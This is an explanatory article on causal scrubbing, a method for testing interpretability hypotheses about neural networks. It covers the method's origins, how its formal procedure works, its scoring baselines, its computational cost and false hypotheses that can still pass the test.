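# Causal scrubbing: why few researchers used it and how it changed the testing of interpretability hypotheses

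## Explaining a network's behaviour, and how explanations were checked before 2022

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing whether a proposed explanation of a neural network's inner workings is correct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in December 2022. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out, from its weights and intermediate values, what algorithm produces a particular behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a complicated binary back into readable source code.

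By 2022 researchers had several explanations of this kind for language models, but almost every group checked its explanations differently. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed one procedure for checking almost all of them. The procedure is to replace every internal value that the explanation implies can be replaced, then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

### The transformer as a graph

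Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind GPT and similar models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the network then converts them into scores, called logits, for every token that could come next.

Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP works on each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, used in one of the two main examples below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

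An attention head uses query and key vectors to determine where it reads from, and a separate value vector to determine what it carries across. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position it can read from, and the better the match, the more it reads from that position. Explanations often treat queries, keys and values as three separate routes into a head, because each can depend on different earlier parts of the network.

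Transformers are easier to take apart than they look, thanks to the residual stream. This is a running vector at each position. Every head and every MLP reads from it and adds its own output back in, so that by the last layer it is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the heads' results together and multiply them by one large matrix, which hides each head's separate contribution. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own smaller matrix and adding the products. A researcher can therefore study what one head's term contributes without changing the other terms.

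In this view, the network is a computational graph. Its nodes are computations (heads, MLPs, embeddings), and its edges show which output feeds into which later computation. An activation is the value a node computes on a given input. A circuit is a part of the graph that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour.

### Two circuits: induction and indirect objects

Induction heads are the best-known circuit in language models. They complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat". The rule works for any A and B, so it also covers sequences that were not in the network's training data. The explainer *Induction heads* illustrates this with the first and last name of a person who does not appear in the training data.

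The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head attends to that position and copies "sat" from it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer ones, as expected from this mechanism.

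The other circuit is larger and messier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, or IOI. For example, if a sentence opens by mentioning that Mary and John went to a store and then continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A person could do the task in three steps: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

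Wang and colleagues, from Redwood and UC Berkeley, identified 26 attention heads in seven classes that implement something like this. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads then steer later heads away from "John" ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence), and name mover heads copy the remaining name. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the duplicate. Negative name movers push against the right answer, and backup name movers do the name movers' job only when a researcher has disabled the regular ones. These backups make the network awkward to test, because disabling some heads changes what others do.

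### Replacing activations

To find out whether a node matters, researchers overwrite its activation and watch the output. This is ablation, and its variants differ in what goes in as the replacement. Take a name mover head that is outputting "Mary":

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over many sentences. That erases which name the head is outputting but keeps the fact that it is outputting a name.
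- Resampling ablation puts in the output that the same head produces on another sentence drawn from the dataset, say one about Alice and Bob.

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is arbitrary and later parts of the network may rely on a node's average value. They also found that it gave noisy results. Redwood rejected both zero and mean ablation, mainly because they put the network into states it does not normally enter.

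In activation patching, the researcher chooses the second input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the output of one MLP with the saved value, and measure how much the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so any change in the scores comes from the difference in landmark.

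Copying activations from an intact run into a spoiled one shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which parts the behaviour needs. If two heads can each do a job alone, as with a name mover and its backup, spoiling one may change little, and a careless researcher will wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

These methods were already in use before 2022. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used patching to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To locate the bias, they kept the nurse sentence and set one component at a time to the value it takes on the man sentence. In a related experiment on pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2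 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, credits this paper with making causal methods popular.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) came closer to what Redwood would later build, because they tested a definite algorithm. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". The obvious algorithm works out the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT, a language model from Google, runs this algorithm, some vector inside it should hold the word relation. Swapping that vector between two examples should flip the answer when the relations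 differ and not otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. They ran about seven million of them at one location in BERT, one for every pair of examples, and found four groups of examples within which every swap came out as the algorithm predicts. The largest group had 98 of the 2,678 examples, which is far more than chance would produce but a small part of the dataset. The study still tested an explicit algorithm, with a claim about where the network keeps the algorithm's variable and a prediction for each swap. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes it as an early version of causal abstraction, a framework that tests whether a simple causal model and a network respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger and others worked out the framework's theory in 2021 and 2022.

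### What counted as a check in 2022

Three prominent papers of 2022 show how much practice varied.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, made a much bigger claim than that induction heads exist. They argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the way a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. They offered six lines of evidence:

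1. Induction heads form in a short phase early in training, and in-context learning improves sharply in the same phase.
2. Changes to the architecture that shift when the heads can form shift the improvement too.
3. Knocking the heads out of small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. The same heads also do things more abstract than literal copying.
5. In small models the mechanism is traceable step by step, and it looks easy to adapt to more general uses.
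6. Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggests one mechanism throughout.

The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones, and they described the overall case as circumstantial. Readers have no rule for combining six such different lines of evidence. Even the ablations, the most direct of the six, show that a head matters but not that it works the way the two-step explanation describes.

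Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. The first is normal, and the model answers "Seattle". In the second, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model usually stops giving the right answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If the answer comes back, that state carried the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points.

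That pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. To test whether facts are stored there, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of one such MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard benchmark the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is impressive engineering, but it is weaker evidence about where the model stores facts, because it may be possible to insert a fact at a place where the model did not originally keep it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which assumes nothing about where facts are stored, reached 99.6% on the same measure.

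Redwood also objected to the noise, because it puts the network in conditions that don't occur in normal use and may have no effect where an activation is much larger than the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda later reported that results depend heavily on the noise level and that the technique had fallen out of favour. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the same method, including the factor of three.

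Wang and colleagues' check of the IOI circuit was the most systematic. They mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit and tested whether the remaining network could still do the task. They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, as in "Alice and Bob ... Charlie". An average over real IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, and so leaked part of the answer. They left the MLPs intact. They also measured the circuit's faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and reported that it failed the hardest tests.

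### Why Redwood wanted an automatic test

Redwood Research called the field's evaluation methods ad hoc, citing the edited facts and the six lines of evidence as examples. Assessing a result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour, followed by a judgement call. That might work for a handful of papers on small models, but not for large models, subtle effects or big teams.

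Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that should always hold, for instance that sorting a list never changes its length, and a tool automatically generates inputs to look for a counterexample. An interpretability researcher would likewise write down an explanation formally, and a program would derive the experiments from it, "instead of relying on grit and researcher judgment". The researcher could also start with a vague explanation and gradually make it more specific, checking the score at each step.

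"Ad hoc" is a little harsh on the IOI paper, because other people could reuse its criteria. But its approach also had a gap. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood post, that ablations are suited to testing claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. Mean-ablating everything outside the 26 heads gives the same result whether or not the S-inhibition heads do what their name suggests, so two contradictory explanations of the same 26 heads would both pass.

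### Where causal scrubbing came from

The post has eight authors, all from Redwood's interpretability team, including Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. One of the two main influences they acknowledge is the IOI work, which they call a strong inspiration. That work was also done at Redwood, and Shlegeris is an author of both.

Causal scrubbing also drew on the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment and spent much of 2022 studying what an explanation is. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out ARC's approach with an example from number theory. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if one knows of no connection between the two events, it is reasonable to treat them as independent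 and multiply their probabilities. That gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Arguments of this sort are defeasible, meaning that they support a best guess that a later argument can overturn.

Redwood likewise treated a good score as a reason to believe an explanation of a network until someone pointed out a mechanism it missed. Causal scrubbing also uses something like ARC's independence rule, drawing replacement values independently wherever the explanation includes no connection between them.

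One use ARC had in mind also helps to explain why the test had to be mechanical. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts a picture of the diamond for the normal reason, that the diamond is still there, or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. A program could tell these cases apart if it had a formal version of the normal explanation, and no human would need to understand that explanation. ARC named causal scrubbing as another plausible way to formalise explanations for this purpose, and expected it to face much the same difficulties as ARC's own approach. Redwood said applications like this were a large part of its interest in the method.

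The draft also invited readers to apply by 8 November for REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants were to explain behaviours of transformers and test their explanations with causal scrubbing.

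## How causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a test

A program can't test an explanation like "This head detects the repeated name", even if it satisfies a human reader, because it doesn't specify which inputs should be interchangeable for the head, what the head reads, or which later parts of the model use its output. Redwood Research therefore asked researchers to write their explanations in a fixed format that specifies all three.

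### Two graphs and a map

In causal scrubbing, the researcher chooses a dataset $D$ and a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, then tries to explain $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, the average of $f$ over the dataset. Usually $f$ is the network's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct ones. In that case, each input contains a correct label as well as the text, and $f$ consists of the network followed by the loss calculation.

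Other quantities work too. Chan and colleagues mention curve detectors in an image network, where the quantity would be the correlation between a neuron's activity and whether a curve in the picture lies near a certain angle. The dataset is also part of the claim. For example, induction heads react to tokens that merely resemble an earlier one, and an explanation has to cover this only if the dataset contains such cases.

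A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the model. The researcher can draw it in any way that gives the same value as $f$ on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
- $c$ is the correspondence, which maps each node of $I$ to the node of $G$ that supposedly does the same job.

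The map $c$ must be an injective graph homomorphism. "Injective" means that no two nodes of $I$ map to the same node of $G$. "Homomorphism" means that if $u$ feeds into $v$ in the interpretation, then $c(u)$ must feed into $c(v)$ in the model. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and $c$ matches input to input and output to output. The interpretation therefore corresponds to a part of the model with the same shape. By leaving out the other nodes and connections, the researcher claims that they are unimportant for this behaviour.

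Redwood's toy example has an input of three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, plus a label. In the model, nodes A, B and C each take all three numbers as input, node D combines their outputs, and the loss compares D with the label. In the interpretation, A′ checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B′ checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and D′ outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. The map sends A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D. Nothing in the interpretation corresponds to C, or to the connections from $z_2$ and $z_3$ to A and from $z_1$ and $z_3$ to B.

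The map matches A′ with A but doesn't specify how A represents the values of A′. The researcher doesn't have to know whether A represents "yes" by 1, by −7 or by a vector of 64 numbers, because the program tests only whether inputs that give the same value at A′ are interchangeable at A. If A′ gave "no" whenever $z_1 > 3$, and D′ accounted for the reversal, the inputs would fall into the same two groups and the experiments would be identical.

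The interpretation doesn't have to match the labels perfectly either. If D′ is a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, the hypothesis implies that the network is wrong on those inputs too.

### Which values the program may replace

A hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. The first swaps activations between inputs that agree on the claimed feature. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 2) and (4, 1, 3), so if A represents that fact, its activation on one input should work as well as its activation on the other. The same holds for D if it represents whether the first or second number exceeds 3, because the answer is yes for both inputs. It doesn't matter that both numbers exceed 3 in the first input and only one does in the second.

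The second kind applies to whatever the researcher calls unimportant. C's activation can come from any input in the dataset, and so can the copies of $z_2$ and $z_3$ that go into A, even when B's copy of $z_2$ comes from a different input.

Redwood described a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist" because it rules out some swaps and allows all the others. The program makes as many of the allowed swaps as it can in a single run. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. If a researcher copies the whole network into $I$, the hypothesis rules out every swap that could matter and scores 100% without explaining anything.

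Buck Shlegeris of Redwood later concluded that nothing simpler than making all the swaps at once would have worked. He thought the method's core contribution was a single number for a whole explanation, and he saw no other way to get one.

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, unlike the interchange interventions that Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran on BERT, which included swaps that should change the answer. When a reader of Redwood's post suggested adding swaps that should break the behaviour, one of the team replied that this might be a good idea, but the worry was that such swaps could put the network in such an unusual state that even a correct explanation would fail. The two approaches are similar enough that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats causal scrubbing within its framework.

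### From the output back to the input

The program starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its label is the one the final answer has to match.
2. Go to the output node and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If the interpretation includes that connection, draw a new input that agrees with the current reference on the claimed feature. Move to the feeding node, make the new input the reference there, and repeat the procedure.
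4. If the interpretation leaves the connection out, draw any input at random, run the network on it as usual, and take the value that the feeding node has.
5. On reaching the input node, return the current reference.
6. Once a node has all its incoming values, compute its output with the network's own weights and pass it on towards the output.

The program repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. Redwood called this average the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed expectation should be close to the ordinary average of $f$.

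In step 3, the reference changes as the program moves backwards. To see why this matters in the toy network, we can treat the three numbers as dice rolls and start with the reference (5, 6, 2), whose label is "yes".

- For D, the program needs an input with the same answer, and draws (4, 1, 3).
- For A, it needs an input that agrees with (4, 1, 3) about the first number, and draws (6, 2, 5). Only the 6 matters, so A's second and third numbers come from another random input, say (3, 6, 4). A therefore reads 6, 6, 4.
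- For B, it needs a second number of 3 or less, because (4, 1, 3) has one, and draws (1, 3, 6). B's first and third numbers come from (5, 2, 1), so B reads 5, 3, 1.
- For C, it takes any input, say (2, 5, 1).

A now finds a number above 3 and B does not, so D correctly outputs "yes". B would have found one on the original reference input, where the second number was 6. The program could reverse B's result because it had already replaced D's input as a whole. The numbers that reached the network came from five different inputs, and the label came from a sixth.

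Despite this mixing, each draw on its own is an ordinary sample from the dataset. If 75% of inputs have the answer "yes", the reference input has that answer 75% of the time, and in those cases the program picks a "yes" input at random. The replacement therefore has the same distribution as the original, and this remains true at each later step. Chan and colleagues prove that every node of the interpretation receives the same joint distribution of values as it would on normal data. They also prove that, of all the ways to draw inputs under this constraint, causal scrubbing has maximum entropy, meaning its draws are as random as the constraint allows.

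In step 4, if several unimportant nodes feed into the same node, the program takes all their values from one random input. If it picked an input for each node separately, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, drawing an attention layer as 12 heads instead of one node would mix values from 12 inputs. The program uses separate inputs for unimportant nodes that feed into different important nodes.

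Step 3 also has a practical weakness, because it works only if the dataset contains a suitable replacement. Redwood's example is a hypothesis about a passage with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A collection of web text probably contains only one such passage, so the program can only replace it with itself, and that part of the hypothesis goes untested.

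Agreement must also be exact. If a node tracks a continuous quantity, the program will not swap 0.50 for 0.51. Redwood admitted that this was inconsistent, since it was willing to accept hypotheses that scored less than 100%. The team had tried a more general version, in which the researcher assigns probabilities to swaps, but had not settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

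### The score on a small example

Redwood reported results as the share of performance recovered. The original model's loss counts as 100%, and the loss after randomly shuffling the labels counts as 0%:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

If we measure accuracy instead of loss, we can work out the toy example by hand. Each die exceeds 3 with probability 1/2. Suppose the model always answers correctly and works exactly as the interpretation above describes.

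Three quarters of the labels are then "yes". After shuffling, the model's answer and the label are unrelated. They agree if both are "yes" or both are "no", which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. So 62.5% accuracy counts as 0%, and 100% accuracy counts as 100%.

The full hypothesis recovers all of the model's performance. Whichever inputs the program draws for A and B, together they give the same answer as the input drawn for D, which has the same answer as the reference input.

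Now suppose a researcher claims that only the first number matters. The program keeps the information about the first number, but B's value comes from a random input. If the first number exceeds 3, which happens half the time, the answer is "yes" and correct whatever B does. If it doesn't, the right answer depends on the second number, and the network gives B's verdict on an unrelated roll. It is right half the time. The accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%, and the hypothesis recovers

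$$\frac{75 - 62.5}{100 - 62.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A researcher could also name the right parts but mistake what each one does. Suppose the researcher claims that A checks the second number and B checks the first, when the reverse is true. The program then preserves the second number when it draws an input for A and the first when it draws one for B. Each node therefore reads a random roll, so the answer is unrelated to the label and accuracy falls to 62.5%.

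| Hypothesis | Accuracy after scrubbing | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A checks the first number, B the second | 100% | 100% |
| D gives the right answer, no claim about A or B | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first number matters | 75% | 33% |
| A checks the second number, B the first | 62.5% | 0% |
| Nothing matters | 62.5% | 0% |

Ablating everything except A, B and D would leave the accuracy at 100%, so it would not reveal the mix-up. Causal scrubbing reveals it because the claimed feature determines which values the program keeps. As the second row shows, a researcher who says nothing about A and B also gets 100%, so a score means little without its hypothesis.

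### Why the baseline matters

The figure of one third depends on which baseline counts as zero, so the same experiment can give different figures. Always answering "yes" in the toy example would be right 75% of the time, and against that baseline the claim that only the first number matters recovers nothing. It recovers half against a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time.

Chan and colleagues chose shuffled labels as the zero point because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. Someone with no explanation could propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and scrubbing under that hypothesis amounts to shuffling the labels, which makes this a natural zero. Chan and colleagues also warned that the percentage means little as a fraction, since it can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and that it is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses about the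 same behaviour.

Using the loss on shuffled labels as the zero point makes hypotheses about confident models look better than they are, though. Confident mistakes produce a very high loss, and shuffling the labels creates many of them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, who also worked at Redwood, pointed out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) that if a network is usually right with high confidence, its loss on mismatched inputs and labels is so high that even a poor hypothesis will seem to recover nearly all of the loss. They suggested two better zero points: the loss from giving every answer the same probability, and the loss from giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

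The model in Redwood's other main experiment has this problem. It is a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, meaning every parenthesis is properly matched, or unbalanced. Its loss is 0.0003 normally and 4.30 with shuffled labels. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69, and so recover 84% of the performance on this scale.

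The second choice in designing the score was to compare average losses instead of comparing the two sets of outputs input by input. Chan and colleagues argued that comparing individual outputs would require a researcher to explain random noise as well. For instance, a researcher would have to explain the exact outputs of a network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting. The drawback of averaging is that better performance on some inputs can hide worse performance on others.

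### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Zero and mean ablation are simpler than drawing values from other inputs, but Redwood's argument against them starts from what researchers mean when they say a part of a network "doesn't matter". Redwood took this to mean that the network may depend on the part's usual range of values, but not on which value goes with which input. Researchers can't mean that the network doesn't use the part at all, because replacing its activation with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Resampling tests the weaker claim because it keeps the usual values but breaks their link to the input.

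Chan and colleagues describe problems with replacing a part's activation with its average or with zero. The average may be a value the part never takes. If a head's activations fall into two clusters, one for "yes" and one for "no", the mean lies between them, where no activations occur. Later layers weren't trained on such values, so they may not handle them sensibly. Zero can be just as unnatural.

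The effect on the score is then partly luck. Suppose a network predicts a number, and setting some part to its mean happens to raise all the predictions. The ablation appears to help on data where the network normally predicts too low and to do harm where it predicts too high, although the part may be irrelevant in both cases.

Replacing a module's output with a constant can also trigger a backup. In Chan and colleagues' example, a network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but it was trained with dropout, which switches parts off at random, so it has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero makes M3 take over, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. If M2's output is instead replaced with its output on another input, M2 is still active but supplies wrong information, and performance drops. Chan and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, but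 Wang and colleagues' backup name movers show that real networks can have backups.

I find the argument about meaning stronger than the one about unnatural states.

Resampling keeps each part within its usual range, but it can still produce combinations that never occur. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe three nodes that all compute the same thing, followed by a node that averages them. The average is a normal value if all three values come from one replacement input, but if they come from three different inputs, it may be a value that the rest of the network has never received. Causal scrubbing limits this problem by using one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same place, but it mixes inputs freely elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI have since defended mean ablation.

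### Rewriting the network to test finer claims

The claims so far have been about whole nodes, but many explanations concern only part of a node. For example, a researcher may believe that a head stores a feature along one direction in its output vector and that the rest of the vector is irrelevant. The definition of $G$ allows such claims because $G$ can be any graph that computes the same function as the model.

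The simplest rewrite adds and subtracts the same thing. One of the Redwood team gave this version for an MLP:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(x) + \big(\text{MLP}(x) - f(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the researcher's guess at what the MLP computes (not the behaviour being explained), and the bracket is the residual, which contains whatever the guess misses. The equation is true for any $f$. The researcher then claims that the residual is unimportant, and the program tests this by replacing it with the residual from another input. Little changes if the guess is good, but a poor guess leaves information that the network needs in the residual, so the score falls.

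Causal scrubbing can test claims about directions in the same way. Suppose a head outputs (3, 4) on one input and (1, −2) on another, and the claim is that only the first coordinate matters. The rewrite splits (3, 4) into (3, 0) + (0, 4). Scrubbing keeps the first term and replaces the second with (0, −2) from the other input, which gives (3, −2). The same method works for directions that don't line up with a coordinate.

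Rewriting also gets around the rule that each node of $I$ points to only one node of $G$, and that no two nodes of $I$ point to the same one. In the parenthesis model, Redwood believed that two heads check whether the string has equally many opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. A researcher can put this check into the interpretation twice, once for each head, or merge the heads into one node of the model. Redwood used two copies, which makes the test harder to pass because the program can draw a different input for each head. It also grouped together everything outside the three heads it considered important, which left a graph of only five computations.

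A lookup table that lists the right output for every input is also an exact rewrite, but nobody would call it an explanation. Chan and colleagues counted the permission to rewrite among the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

### Treeification and its cost

A node's output often goes to several places, and a hypothesis may treat those places differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

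$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The output of $f_0$ appears twice, once inside $f_1$ and once in the final sum. Suppose a researcher thinks that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$. Replacing $f_0$'s activation everywhere would also change the final sum, so it would test the wrong claim.

Treeification solves this by giving every path from input to output its own copy of the input:

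$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test the claim, the program changes $x_3$ and keeps the other three the same. Every replacement in causal scrubbing amounts to choosing inputs for copies like these, because replacing a node's activation is the same as replacing all the inputs upstream of it.

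In the parenthesis experiment, testing the most detailed hypothesis meant combining up to 51 inputs in one run. Two heads used four inputs each, a third used 42 (one for each position in the string), and the rest of the model shared one.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In a model with 12 heads and one MLP per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or skip them all (13 options), then go through the MLP or skip it (2 options), which gives 26 routes through each layer. With 12 layers, as in GPT-2 small, the total is 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, before counting token positions. Treating queries, keys and values as separate ways into each head raises the number of routes per layer to 74 and the total to 74¹², or about 10²². A two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer has only 9² = 81 paths.

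The program avoids building the full tree by following only the connections in the interpretation. When it reaches an unimportant node, it runs that part of the network once, in the normal way. The amount of computation therefore depends on how detailed the interpretation is. But the program visits an important node once for every path from it to the output. When a reader asked about this, a member of the Redwood team confirmed that the worst case is exponential in the size of the interpretation and said the team had already tried several times to fix this.

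Programs usually avoid repeated work by saving a result and reusing it, but this helps only if the input is the same each time, and causal scrubbing keeps drawing new inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used just two inputs per run, a reference and a replacement, so their software could compute a repeated term such as $f_0(x)$ once and store it. *Observable Propagation* (2023) used their method to find important paths but still avoided the treeification step because it required too much computation.

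## What a high or low score can prove: formal analysis and deliberately wrong hypotheses

If a hypothesis is true, the model should perform about as well after any swap it allows, so a bad score is evidence against the hypothesis. A good score is weaker evidence for it, because false hypotheses can also make correct predictions. For example, someone who believes that the sun circles the earth can still predict when it will rise.

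Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, searched for false hypotheses that pass the test. Redwood supported the project with its software, computing resources and advice. Buck Shlegeris wrote in the comments that he regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and would rather have said that it computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which the researcher can compare with what the network does. He still couldn't see how a true hypothesis could fail, though he was unsure how much a middling score should count against a hypothesis.

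### Programs with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain how a trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether causal scrubbing has judged an explanation correctly. Scheurer and colleagues got around this by writing their own small programs and treating them as the model. Causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so if a wrong explanation passes on a toy program, the method has really failed. But we can't infer from this how often it fails that way in trained networks.

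Their first program adds four random digits from left to right, as $((x_0+x_1)+x_2)+x_3$. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits, and resampled 10,000 times for each. The correct order had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. The order that starts with $x_1+x_0$ also had an error of about 0, because the first sum is the same either way. Other orders had higher errors, which increased with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. All 24 orders give the same total, so comparing only the final answers couldn't have separated them.

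### When one node could hide several algorithms

The next program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis has a single node that checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. Its scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

The two checks are extensionally equal for positive numbers, meaning that they give the same output for every input in the dataset. But the program computes two reciprocals, which the hypothesis doesn't mention. Scheurer and colleagues compare this to saying that part of a network sorts a list, which would be true whether it used quicksort, mergesort or any other sorting algorithm.

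Shlegeris replied that this limit applies only to claims about a single node. A researcher who thinks the network uses quicksort can break quicksort into steps and map each step to a part of the network. If the network really uses mergesort, those parts won't contain the claimed values and the score will fall. Scheurer and colleagues agreed, but worried that when one algorithm seems the obvious way to do a task, people forget how little a one-node claim establishes.

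The comparisons $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ and $x_0 > x_1$ are equivalent for positive digits but can differ on other inputs. If $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, the first is true and the second is false. A perfect score on positive digits can't reveal this difference.

The rules for rewriting a network allow a claim that explains even less. If a model never makes a mistake, its loss is 0 on every input, so a node that always outputs 0 is an exact rewrite of the network together with its loss calculation. Chan and colleagues pointed this out themselves and said causal scrubbing checks whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening.

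### Cancellation

A more serious failure occurs when a hypothesis gets the outputs wrong but still passes. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is still 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, even though the loss on each input has changed by 0.3. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation.

In the simplest example, the inputs are pairs of bits and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ (the XOR function). The model always outputs the first bit. The hypothesis is that the model outputs the second, so the program keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

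| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Loss | Mean loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measured scrubbed loss was 0.51, and Scheurer and colleagues attributed the difference from 0.50 to sampling noise. We can check this with a standard bound that Asiaee (2026) recommends for such scores in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. If a score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance, the measured average is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$ of the true one with 95% confidence. For 10,000 trials, this margin is about 0.014, so 0.51 is compatible with 0.50. Asiaee complains that interpretability papers usually report a single number without a margin.

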